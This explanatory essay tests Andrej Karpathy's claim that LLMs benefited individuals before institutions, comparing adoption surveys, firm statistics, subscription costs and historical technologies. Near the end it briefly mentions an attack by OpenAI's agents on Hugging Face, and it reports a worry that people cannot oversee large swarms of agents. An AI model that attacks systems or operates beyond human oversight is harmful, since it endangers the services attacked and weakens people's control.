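# Karpathy's "Power to the people": did large language models reach individuals before institutions?

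## What Karpathy claimed and how the argument runs

On 7 April 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted a short blog essay, *Power to the people*, about the diffusion of large language models (LLMs), meaning their spread from first users to the rest of society. He argued that this diffusion had run backwards, with ordinary people gaining from LLMs sooner and more than companies and governments had. An LLM, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and then answers, writes and codes in response to ordinary language.

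Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later director of AI at Tesla, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system. In May 2026, a year after the essay, he joined Anthropic to work on training its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

The essay contains one statistic and no references. Karpathy argues mostly from his own observations and what he considers obvious about organisations, so anyone testing the claim first has to break the argument into its parts.

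### The premises and the conclusion

Laid out in order, the reasoning in Karpathy's essay has six steps.

1. Powerful new technologies usually spread from the top down. Governments or armed forces have them first, then companies, then individuals. Karpathy's examples are electricity, cryptography, computers, flight, the internet and GPS, and his explanation is that new technologies tend to be scarce, to need a lot of capital and to demand specialist skill.
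2. People who want to use an LLM face none of those barriers. The models cost little or nothing, respond quickly through a web page, and work in the user's own language, slang included.
3. Individuals took them up very fast. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users when Karpathy wrote, and he called it the fastest growing consumer application in history.
4. An LLM performs adequately, though short of expert level, across a very wide range of fields. That adds more to a person, who is usually expert in one thing at most, than to an organisation that already employs many kinds of expert.
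5. Organisations work under tighter constraints and change slowly, so they get less out of the same tool.
6. Individuals therefore get most of the benefit, "at least for the moment and in aggregate across society".

Step 6 does not depend on step 1. If the history of electricity or flight turned out to be messier than Karpathy supposes, he would have to drop the word "reversal" but could keep his claim about who gains from LLMs. The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, for which he has no data. The statistic belongs to step 3, which concerns uptake.

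### Why organisations would gain less

The argument from breadth (step 4) is the most original part of the essay. A furniture restorer who works alone might need a contract for a large commission, a website, and an analysis of three years of invoices to find out which jobs are profitable. Her expertise is in furniture, so without an LLM she hires three people or, more likely, copies a contract from somewhere, puts up a poor website and never does the analysis. A firm of two hundred people has a lawyer, a web developer and an analyst on the payroll.

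In an invented example, the restorer scores 2 out of ten at each of the three jobs, the firm's specialists score 8 and the LLM scores 6. With the LLM, the restorer goes from 2 to 6 on all three. The firm stays at 8, since it has no reason to replace a specialist with something worse, but it works faster. Its lawyer starts from a machine-written draft, and its developer leaves the routine code to the model. Karpathy describes this as an organisation becoming "a bit better at the things it could already do", while the individual does things that were out of reach before.

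The same case looks different when measured in money. Suppose the three specialists earn $80,000 each and save a tenth of their time. That time is worth $24,000 a year. The restorer might have paid $5,000 for the three jobs, if she had paid for them at all. By this measure the firm gains almost five times as much as she does, although her working life has changed more than anyone's at the firm. Whether people like her gain more in total than firms depends on how many there are of each and on what they would have done otherwise.

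Karpathy moves between these two measures without saying so. He writes that LLMs have been more "life altering" for individuals, which compares people with their own earlier abilities. In the next sentence he writes that ordinary people are getting "the majority of the benefit", which is about their share of the total. The argument from breadth supports the first claim quite well, but it doesn't establish that individuals get most of the benefit.

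The restorer's 6 is also doubtful because she, unlike the firm's lawyer, cannot tell a sound clause from a bad one. Karpathy himself calls LLMs "fallible", but he treats their errors mainly as a difficulty for organisations. A mistake in the restorer's contract does her no harm until a client refuses to pay, and by then the draft has long been counted as a success. Still, the realistic alternative was often a worse contract or none, so some gain probably remains. How much depends on how often the drafts contain errors that a layperson misses.

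His second reason is that an organisation's work has more constraints and a smaller margin for error. An organisation has old software to connect to, a house style, security rules, privacy duties, several languages to serve, regulators to satisfy and lawsuits to avoid. Much of this is hard to fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. An employee who passes on a hallucination (a confident falsehood from the model) may lose their job, while someone using the model to plan a holiday might only end up at a bad restaurant.

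The third reason is inertia. Karpathy lists culture, precedent, turf wars that get worse during rapid change, communication overhead, the difficulty of retraining a dispersed workforce, and bureaucracy. None of these is specific to LLMs, and he does not claim otherwise.

Some of these reasons would weaken sooner than others as models improve. Breadth matters so much because the models of spring 2025 were broad but shallow. If the LLM in the example scores 9 instead of 6, the firm can use it to replace its specialists or multiply their output, and the money comparison shifts further towards the firm. The constraints also loosen once a model can take in a company's files and makes fewer mistakes. Inertia lasts longer, but it only delays an organisation's gains, which may still be larger in the end.

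Karpathy warned that the pattern depended on a narrow dynamic range, meaning that the largest budget could buy only slightly better AI performance than people could get for little or nothing. In April 2025, he wrote, Bill Gates was using the same GPT-4o as everyone else. Once money could buy a "dramatically better ChatGPT", Karpathy expected large organisations to buy more intelligence and rich individuals to pull away from the rest of society.

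### Access, use, benefit and power

"Power to the people" contains at least four separate claims. Each could be true while the next is false, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it | What Karpathy offers |
|---|---|---|
| Access: individuals could use LLMs first | The dates on which people, companies and governments could each use comparable models | Free or cheap public models; Bill Gates has the same one as everyone else |
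| Use: individuals did use them first | Adoption rates for all three groups over time | 400 million weekly ChatGPT users; no figure for organisations |
| Benefit: individuals gained more | Some measure of value for each group, in money, time or results | A list of common uses, and the three reasons why organisations lag |
| Power: individuals gained influence over institutions, or independence from them | Changes in who gets their way in markets, courts, workplaces or politics | The title, and a contrast with science fiction in which generals control the AI |

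The evidence on access is good, but it shows that individuals got the technology at the same time as everyone else, not earlier. If Gates and a student use the same model on the same day, neither was first. Simultaneous access is already unusual for a technology this capable, and Karpathy could have limited his argument to that. But it is a more modest claim than a reversal of the usual order, and a forecaster would draw more modest conclusions from it.

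Karpathy's figure of 400 million users is very large, but it covers only individuals at one moment. Showing that they adopted large language models before organisations did would require dated figures for both groups. Karpathy relies on general knowledge for his claim that organisations were behind.

User counts alone do not show how much people benefit. A weekly count treats someone who asked one idle question the same as someone who drafted a lease or learned enough statistics to pass an exam. People who come back to a product presumably get something from it, even when it is free, but that only puts the benefit above zero. The count also blurs the line between individuals and organisations. An employee who writes a report with a personal ChatGPT account is counted as an individual user, though the employer gets the report. User counts can also understate large benefits to organisations,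 since an insurer that puts ten million claims through a model might show up as a single customer.

The essay's claim about power is its least supported. When Karpathy calls ChatGPT a major multiplier of "an individual's power level", he means capability, the number of things a person can do. Power in the political sense is relative. If a tenant and a landlord both write better letters with an LLM, both are more capable, but neither has gained an advantage over the other. A large increase in everybody's capability could leave the balance between citizens and institutions unchanged, or shift it toward institutions if they use theirs better. Karpathy came closer to this point in an April 2026 post on using AI to hold governments to account, where he added that the same tools can "cut the other way".

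### The talk of June 2025

Karpathy repeated the thesis two months later in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a keynote to students at AI Startup School, an event in San Francisco run by the startup investor Y Combinator. The video came out on 19 June 2025, and Karpathy included the essay in the accompanying links. He gave almost the same list of earlier technologies, but added that the military used early computers for ballistics, whereas he was using the new "magical computer" to help him boil an egg.

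The claim also shifted between the essay and the later talk, from who benefits most to who uses the technology first. In the talk, Karpathy says governments and corporations are normally "the first users" of a new technology, and this time they are "lagging behind the adoption of all of us". That version is easier to test, since surveys can count adopters. It is also weaker, because millions of people can be the first to use a technology for something like help with boiling an egg without gaining very much.

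Karpathy told the students that LLMs were "in the hands of all of us", but other parts of the talk qualify this. He compared the companies that train LLMs to electricity utilities, which build the grid at great expense and sell metered access, and to chip factories, with research secrets concentrating inside them. He placed LLMs at about the stage that computing had reached in the 1960s, when machines cost so much that users shared time on a central one, and said that the personal computing revolution had not happened yet. He also mentioned that several leading models had gone down a few days earlier and left people unable to work, which he called an "intelligence brownout". People were therefore using LLMs on machines that somebody else ran. This doesn't undermine the claim about use, but it matters for the claim about power because whoever runs the machines can raise the price or withdraw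 the service.

In the talk, Karpathy also illustrates vibe coding, his term for making software by describing it in plain language without reading the code. He built a basic iPhone app in a day although he could not program in Swift, the language it required. He then made MenuGen, which turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. He had a demonstration running on his laptop within hours, but adding logins, payments, a domain name and a public deployment took another week, nearly all of it spent clicking through settings in a browser. Shawn Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, recorded the lesson from the talk as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a demonstration only has to work once, while a product has to work every time.

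In the essay, Karpathy argues that constraints of this sort hold organisations back, but MenuGen ran into them even though only one person worked on it. His distinction between individuals and organisations may really be one between things people make for themselves, where a rough result will do, and things they make for others. If so, individuals gain most in private life and hobbies, and their advantage shrinks as soon as they try to earn a living from what they make.

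### The restatement of December 2025

On 19 December 2025 Karpathy returned to the thesis in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, a list of the changes that had struck him most that year. His main example was now vibe coding. He wrote that AI became good enough during 2025 to build impressive programs from instructions in English, so programming was no longer reserved for trained professionals but was "something anyone can do". He called this another instance of what he had described in April.

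Karpathy made the claim more strongly in December than in April. In April he wrote that technologies "usually" spread from the top down, but by December he was describing LLMs as "in sharp contrast to all other technology so far". He also dropped the qualification "at least for the moment" and expanded the groups that gain less than regular people from two to three, listing "professionals, corporations and governments".

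That third group changes the thesis's predictions. In April, Karpathy separated individuals from organisations, so a lawyer practising alone was among the winners. In December he separated laypeople from experts, which puts the same lawyer on the other side. The argument from breadth fits the new division well, perhaps better than the old one, because someone who already has the expertise has less to gain from an adequate imitation of it. The arguments from constraints and inertia do not fit it at all, since a lawyer working alone does not face problems such as turf wars between colleagues.

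Karpathy's evidence also fits poorly with the new wording. Right after the sentence about regular people, he says that vibe coding lets trained professionals write a great deal of software that would otherwise never exist. His examples are all from his own work, and he is one of the most experienced people in the field. He vibe coded a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces for a model) in the programming language Rust without having to learn Rust to that level. He also made several small apps he wanted, and even built whole throwaway programs to track down a single bug. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who insists that vibe coding and AI-assisted programming are different things with some overlap, has a collection of 244 vibe-coded tools. Neither man's examples show much about what someone who has never programmed can do with vibe coding, or how much it benefits them.

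The review also describes a way for organisations to catch up, though Karpathy does not connect it with the thesis. He expected software companies to turn general models into working "professionals" for particular industries by supplying them with private data, sensors and feedback. He praised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent (an LLM that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a computer terminal), because it runs on the user's own machine with the user's files and context. In April he had argued that organisations gained so little partly because it was hard to get their context into a model, and the products he praised eight months later deal with that difficulty. He also thought that the industry had realised far less than a tenth of what LLMs could already do, which leaves most of the benefit still to be shared out.

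## How to check whether individuals really came first

Karpathy's claim that LLMs reversed the usual order is right only if earlier technologies spread from governments to companies and then to individuals. GPS and the computer did spread in that order, and the internet more or less did, but electricity did not.

### The technologies on Karpathy's list

| Technology | Who developed it | Who used it first | When US households got it |
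|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Private inventors and their companies; Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 | Offices, shops and rich households | About 35% by 1920, 68% by 1930 |
| Computers | University of Pennsylvania engineers with Army money; they finished ENIAC, a machine for calculating artillery tables, in 1945 | The Army, then the Census Bureau (1951) and large companies | 8% in 1984, 51% in 2000 |
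| Internet | Researchers with Defense Department money; they linked the first four sites of its forerunner, ARPANET, in 1969 | Universities and laboratories, then companies | 18% in 1997, 50% in 2001 |
| GPS | The Defense Department, from 1973 | The armed forces, then surveyors in the 1980s | Handheld and car receivers in the 1990s, phones in the 2000s |

GPS is Karpathy's best example of a technology that reached institutions before individuals. The US government had it first and, until May 2000, kept the better version for itself by deliberately degrading the civilian signal.

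Electricity is Karpathy's worst example. It did not start with an army or a ministry, and the banker J. P. Morgan had electric light in his Manhattan home in 1882, long before most factories ran on electric power. Warren Devine (1983) found in *From Shafts to Wires* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half by about 1920. By then roughly a third of homes had electricity too, so companies were ahead of households, but not by a long time. Poor and rural people waited longest, and around nine in ten American farms still had no electricity in 1930.

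### What employees brought to work

Personal computers are a harder test for the claim that LLMs are unique. Hobbyists were assembling them from kits in 1975, and the first popular ready-made models, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977. After the spreadsheet program VisiCalc came out in 1979, accountants and managers began buying Apple IIs for their own desks, sometimes without telling the department that ran the company's mainframe. IBM didn't release its PC until 1981.

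Smartphones entered the workplace through both employers and individuals. Employers gave BlackBerry phones to executives and sales staff, but Apple sold the iPhone to consumers from 2007, and employees connected their own phones to company email. IT departments then had to write "bring your own device" policies. By then consultants already used the term "consumerization" of IT for the general pattern in which people adopt a technology privately and bring it to work. Aaron Levie, who founded the cloud storage company Box, called the arrival of generative AI "almost a one-to-one parallel". He recalled that in the early 2010s frustrated employees signed up for Box in a web browser and brought it into their companies, and that the IT department hardly knew for perhaps two years.

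Karpathy's December 2025 claim that LLMs are in sharp contrast to all other technology so far is therefore too strong. LLMs still differ in degree, and Bick, Blandin and Deming measured that difference in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024, with questions modelled on those the government had used to track computers since 1984.

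| Share using the technology | Computers, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For work (employed adults) | 25% | 27% |
| Outside work (all adults) | 5% | 34% |

Generative AI was about as widely used at work two years after ChatGPT as computers were three years after the IBM PC. Outside work, generative AI was used far more widely. This is the best evidence for a reversal of any kind, since people in 1984 used computers mainly because their employers had them. Bick and colleagues suggest cost as a likely reason. A computer in 1984 was expensive and stayed on the desk, while ChatGPT is free to anyone who already has a phone or a laptop. The survey questions also differ, because the 1984 one covered use "at home" and the new one covers any use outside the job, including on a phone on a bus.

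The comparison of adoption speed depends on the starting dates, which the economists chose partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when three popular home computers were on sale, would make computer adoption look even slower. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 from 39% to 45%, and concludes that generative AI was adopted faster than the PC at work as well.

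The early users were not representative of "regular people" either. About 40% of workers with a degree used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 20% of those without one, nearly the same split as for computers in 1984. Younger and better-paid workers were also more likely to be early users of both technologies.

### Who built LLMs, and who had them before ChatGPT

Companies built the leading LLMs, rather than individuals or governments. Google researchers published the underlying design, the transformer, in 2017, and OpenAI trained its models with a billion dollars that Microsoft had invested in 2019. Individuals could therefore have come before institutions only in using LLMs.

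Some companies had access to LLMs before the public did. OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to selected developers in June 2020, and Microsoft licensed it that September. By 2021 a large software company had given some of its customer support staff an assistant built on GPT-3. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022. Individuals were the first to use LLMs in very large numbers with no employer or developer in between.

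The official versions for institutions came later, so Karpathy's order holds at least for governments. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, with the security and administrative controls that large companies ask for, in August 2023. The US Air Force started an experimental chatbot in June 2024. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service meant for about three million military, civilian and contract staff, in December 2025, three years after anybody with a web browser could use something similar.

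### Counting the users

Individuals, firms and governments each have their own statistics, collected in different ways. For individuals, Bick, Blandin and Deming run a quarterly survey and publish the results as three series: *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*. For firms, the main source is a U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks whether the business used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's most recent summary is *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares both surveys with an Atlanta Fed survey of executives.

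Microsoft estimates worldwide use by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Outlets such as IT之家 reported the second-quarter results in September, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). OpenAI published its user count in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). For government use, the US Government Accountability Office counted projects at eleven agencies in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

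| Population | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 18 to 64 | Q2 2026 | Use generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% |
| US adults, 18 to 64 | Q2 2026 | Use it outside work | 54.8% |
| Employed US adults, 18 to 64 | Q2 2026 | Use it for their job | 45.2% |
| US firms | To 3 May 2026 | Used AI of any kind in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| US labour force | November 2025 | Works for a firm whose executives report AI use | 78% |
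| People aged 15 to 64 worldwide | Q2 2026 | Used a generative AI product | 18.8% |
| OpenAI's users worldwide | September 2026 | Weekly users | 1.2 billion |
| Eleven US federal agencies | 2024 | Generative AI projects | 282, up from 32 in 2023 |

Private use has exceeded use at work throughout the American series. The lead was under three percentage points in the summer of 2024 and has been about eight to eleven points since, so use at work is not catching up quickly.

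The levels of use are less certain than the trend. Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the second quarter of 2026 was 33.0%, little more than half the survey's 61.8%. The survey counts anyone who reports using the tools, however rarely, and Microsoft has to infer use outside its own products. Microsoft's worldwide figure is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. At 18.8% of the roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, it implies about one billion users of all generative AI products, fewer than OpenAI alone reports each week. Some of OpenAI's users are outside that age range and some may have more than one account, but Microsoft may also be missing people.

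The federal count cannot be turned into a rate, because one project may serve three analysts or an entire department, and the count leaves out officials who quietly use a chatbot to tidy up a memo.

### Why personal and firm rates do not compare

In February 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 27% of American adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, and the Census Bureau found that 5.4% of firms were using AI. The first figure is five times the second, but this doesn't show that individuals were five times as far along, because it compares people who had ever used ChatGPT with firms that were using AI at the time.

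To illustrate the mistake, suppose 100 firms have ten staff each, 40% of staff use a chatbot, each independently of the others, and 10 firms report using AI. The chance that nobody in a given firm uses a chatbot is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6%, so about 99% of the firms have at least one user. The adoption rate for the same workplaces is therefore 10% if one counts firms that report using AI, 40% if one counts staff who use a chatbot, and about 99% if one counts firms with at least one user.

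Firm size complicates things further. If one of the hundred firms grows to 1,000 staff and is the only one to report AI, the firm rate is 1%, but half of all staff work for a firm that has AI. The American economy is similarly lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and they are also the heaviest users of AI. Allen considers this the main reason the Census Bureau found AI in 18% of firms at the end of 2025, while the Atlanta Fed's survey implied that 78% of the labour force worked in firms that had it.

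Firm size cannot explain the whole difference, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census Bureau's firms by employment and got only 32%. The rest must come from who answers and what they think the question means. Executives may feel some pressure to report that their company uses AI, and whoever fills in the government's form may count only substantial use.

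Survey wording can greatly change the measured rate of AI adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", which would leave out a manager who drafts emails with ChatGPT. When it changed the question to cover any business function, the rate in manufacturing was 159% higher in the new series than in the old. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* had objected to the old wording and gave a rate of 46.6%, based on Ramp's own business spending data. But Ramp sells corporate cards, and its customers are not a random sample of American firms.

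Bonney and colleagues also asked firms whether their workers used AI in their tasks. The 23% of firms that said yes accounted for 41% of employment. In the same months, about 41% of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. For both figures to be right, nearly everyone at the firms that said yes would have to use AI and almost nobody at the other firms could, which is hard to believe. Either many firms do not know what their staff are doing, or Bick and colleagues' online survey attracts people who like technology. A Federal Reserve survey from October 2025, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that only one worker in four used generative AI on the job, which would fit the firms' answers much better.

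So the firm figures do not show how far organisations lag behind individuals, only that formal adoption and use by staff are partly separate. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in firms that had not adopted it, as happened with the Apple II, and firms that had adopted it but had no workers using it in their tasks.

### Who gained more

Most private use has modest aims. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million sampled messages from May 2024 to June 2025, so no researcher read the conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% within a year. Practical guidance, looking up information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming, Karpathy's most frequent example, made up 4.2% of messages.

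The team, which included OpenAI staff, studied only consumer accounts, leaving out ChatGPT Enterprise and the software that companies build on OpenAI's models. The 73% therefore describes personal accounts, not the public's share of all LLM use. It is also a share of messages, which have no price, so it doesn't measure spending.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much generative AI is worth to its users. They offered Americans a choice between keeping it for a month and giving it up for a payment. Users wanted $98 on average. Multiplied by an estimated 82 million users and twelve months, that gives about $97 billion of consumer surplus for 2024, meaning value beyond what users paid. This was many times what AI companies earned from these products in the United States. But people usually ask more to give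 something up than they would pay to get it, and a few users who value the tool very highly can raise the average even if most would hardly miss it.

Bick and colleagues asked users how many more hours of work they would have needed without generative AI. Their answers implied a saving of 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024. Americans earned around $12 trillion in wages and salaries that year, so at the average wage the saved time was worth roughly $170 billion. This estimate is crude, and the two totals overlap, because someone who refuses to give up ChatGPT for $98 may be thinking of their job. People are also bad at estimating time they did not spend. Still, the comparison does not support Karpathy's claim that ordinary people got most of the benefit, unless workers kept most of the saved time. Some surely did keep some of it, but no survey has established how much.

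The most careful evidence from inside a firm is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which compared more than 5,000 customer support staff as their company introduced a GPT-3 assistant group by group, before ChatGPT existed. Staff with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled gained about 30%, and the most skilled hardly anything. This agrees with half of Karpathy's argument from breadth, since adequate advice helped the people who had the least expertise of their own. But the extra output went to the company, and organisations employ plenty of people who are not yet experts, so they can benefit from such advice too.

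Results for firms in general are much weaker. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, and more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Karpathy's description of the impact as muted and lagging seems right for these firms. However, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially, though successful firms may have more money and attention to spare for it.

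A defender of Karpathy can reply that early access matters even if the measured gains are small. People who started in 2023 have had years to learn where the models fail on their own problems, without waiting for an employer's training course. Chatterji and colleagues found that those who joined early were sending more messages per day in 2025 than when they started, which suggests that they kept finding uses. When their employers adopt LLMs, these people already know how to use them. This is a fair argument that early users are better prepared, but a weaker one that their advantage will last, because much of what they learned was how to get around the weaknesses of models that no longer exist.

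### The people who came last

Karpathy wrote that the future was already here and "shockingly distributed", on a device in everyone's pocket. That month, 51% of American adults never used AI for personal activities, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). By November 2025, that share had fallen to 38%. Microsoft estimates that more than four in five working-age people worldwide still did not use generative AI in the second quarter of 2026.

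Developing countries are also not catching up. In the first quarter of 2026, the rate of AI use was 27.5% in developed countries and 15.4% in developing ones, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). One quarter later the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, so the gap had widened from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. The Star attributes the gap to unequal access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI.

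An LLM is free to a new user only if somebody has already paid for the power line, the phone and the network. People need three of the technologies on Karpathy's list (electricity, computers and the internet) before they can use ChatGPT, so LLMs can't reach individuals in places that don't yet have all three.

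## How to check whether money or position buys better AI

Karpathy's thesis holds only while the largest budget buys AI only slightly better than what people can get for little or no money. In April 2025, he thought nobody could "spend a marginal dollar to get better performance, reliability or autonomy".

Karpathy said the range widens when developers train larger models on more data, let a model compute for longer before it answers, or run many attempts at the same problem in parallel. Distillation narrows the range by training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one.

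Training is a one-time cost. If a model costs $1 billion to train and a billion people use it, training costs a dollar per person, and the developer may well give the model away. But longer computation and parallel attempts cost money on every question, and no developer can give a billion people an hour of computation a day. These two methods are therefore the most likely to favour people who can pay. A larger training run favours them only if the model is also expensive to run or the developer withholds it.

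### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose an LLM solves a certain kind of programming problem 30% of the time, each attempt costs $1, and an automatic test shows whether the program works. With ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7^10), so for $10 the user nearly always gets a working program from the same model. Part of the $10 pays for speed, because someone who makes the attempts one after another and stops at the first success needs only about three on average.

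The calculation fails where nobody can check the answers. If the ten outputs are drafts of a contract, about three are sound, but a user who can't tell which ones still has only a 30% chance of picking a sound draft. Taking the most common answer helps only if the errors differ, and a model that gets a point of law wrong in one draft will probably get it wrong in most of them. The attempts also may not be independent. A model that always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven has a success rate of 30% too, and ten attempts at each problem would not raise it.

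Organisations already employ people who can check drafts. Suppose the furniture restorer and a firm's lawyer both accept every sound draft, but the restorer also accepts half of the faulty ones, while the lawyer accepts one in twenty. The first draft accepted is then sound 46% of the time for the restorer and 90% of the time for the lawyer. Generating more drafts does not improve either figure. Karpathy thought organisations gained little from LLMs because they already had experts, but those experts become more valuable when drafts are easy to produce.

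Developers also use agents to check other agents. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an event where Clement Pang, who builds software for running many agents together, described agents that review code without having seen the discussion behind it. According to Pang, these reviewers regularly spotted an option that the original agent had not considered. The largest efforts are far beyond a private budget. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents on a single task, according to *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026). Davenport wants governments to outlaw large swarms because he thinks people can keep track of perhaps ten agents at most.

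### The $200 subscription of April 2025

"Money can't buy better ChatGPT" was not literally true when Karpathy wrote it. OpenAI had been selling ChatGPT Pro for $200 a month since December 2024. The plan included o1 pro mode, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model that computed for longer and wasn't available on the $20 plan. Pro subscribers also got GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, in late February 2025, about a week before $20 subscribers. Willison's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* already had a section titled "Universal access to the best models lasted for just a few short months".

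The extra money did not buy much, though. By OpenAI's own figures, o1 pro mode solved 86% of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 78% for the ordinary o1. The gap was wider when OpenAI counted only problems that the model solved in all four attempts (80% compared with 67%), so money bought some reliability. The case for paying for GPT-4.5 was weaker, because when Karpathy showed his followers unlabelled answers to five prompts, most preferred those from the older GPT-4o on four. For ordinary users, Karpathy was nearly right that money doesn't buy better AI, but it did buy a small improvement.

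### What a subscription buys in 2026

The difference grew fastest in programming. In a February 2026 post that Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

Two months later he described a growing gap between two groups. One had tried the free version of ChatGPT, often the year before, and still judged AI by its blunders. The other paid for agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. These users could give a model a computer terminal and watch it finish work that would normally take days or weeks. Willison (2026) added that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model. Its knowledge ended in April 2024, so it belonged to the generation of GPT-4o, the model that Bill Gates and everyone else had supposedly both been using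 a year earlier.

Payment was only part of Karpathy's explanation. He wrote that even people who paid $200 a month would see much less improvement in search, writing and advice than in technical work. One reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task. This is easy to arrange when a program either passes its tests or fails them, but much harder for an essay. The other reason is that businesses pay more for programming, so AI companies assign most of their people to it.

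The dynamic range depends on the task. Someone planning a holiday or rewriting a cover letter may still get little from a more expensive model, so Karpathy's condition roughly holds for them. Chatterji and colleagues found that tasks like these make up much of what people ask ChatGPT. The condition no longer holds for people who build software.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in a sample of American electronic receipts that only 4.5% of eligible consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). The median paying user spent $25 a month. The top 1% spent an average of $903 and accounted for 19.5% of all spending, more than the bottom half combined.

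In 2025 Karpathy imagined rich parents buying their child a better AI tutor than other families could afford. The heaviest spenders in the receipts seem to be buying AI for work instead, since many of their purchases are tools for programming, automation and making products. Some of these spenders are probably one-person businesses.

### What a company could get for $120,000

Karpathy's argument that organisations gained less relied on LLMs being "versatile but also shallow and fallible". By April 2026, in a passage Willison quoted, he was writing that OpenAI's best paid-tier Codex model could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire code base. An organisation can buy many such hours. Suppose a company wants to rewrite a large old program, which would take eight engineers a year without AI. One engineer supervising AI agents could do it in three months, with an AI bill of $120,000.

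In this invented case, if each engineer costs $200,000 a year, the company spends roughly $170,000 on the AI and one engineer's time instead of $1.6 million. Someone with a $200-a-month subscription would take 50 years to spend $120,000.

A system that can restructure a whole code base isn't "shallow", but it is still "fallible", which is why the company in the example pays an engineer to supervise the work. But rewriting code suits AI unusually well, because engineers can run the old and new versions side by side and compare the results. The same $120,000 might buy much less in a lawsuit or a merger, where nobody finds out for years whether the advice was good.

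### Karpathy's four groups

In October 2026 Karpathy grouped the world's people by how much of AI's ability they had seen. The table is based on InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026).

| Group | Karpathy's estimate | What they have seen |
|---|---|---|
| People whom LLMs have barely touched | About 6 billion (75%) | Little or nothing |
| Casual users of free products | 1 to 2 billion | A better search engine and some help with writing and simple tasks |
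| Professional users of frontier models, the most capable ones | About 20 million (0.2%) | Agents that complete a complex project from one request, such as copying an app or translating a program into another language |
| People with access to AI companies' internal models | About 5,000 (0.00006%) | Thousands of agents working together for weeks on software, hacking and defence, science or mathematics |

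He gave three explanations for the differences. The first is the size of the task, since a short question cannot show what a model could do in several weeks. The second is that progress is uneven, and fastest in digital work that is valuable and easy to check. The third is access, because free, paid and internal versions differ so much that one person's experience is a poor guide to the best systems. He also thought people were struggling to understand what the AI had done. His examples were the long analysis of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI had published that month. 凤凰网 reported that an unreleased model had written the manuscripts after attempting about 4,000 research problems.

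The numbers are Karpathy's rough estimates. His figure for casual users agrees with OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users, but nobody outside the companies can check his figure of 5,000. Axios reported in May that Karpathy would help start a team at Anthropic that uses Claude to speed up the company's training research, so he is presumably one of the 5,000. That gives him a better view than most people, and a commercial interest in people believing that his employer's unreleased work is far ahead.

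Eighteen months after calling the future "shockingly distributed", Karpathy estimated that three quarters of the world had seen little of it. Some casual users could join the 20 million by paying for a subscription and learning to use agents, but joining the 5,000 generally takes a job at the right company.

### Models that are not for sale

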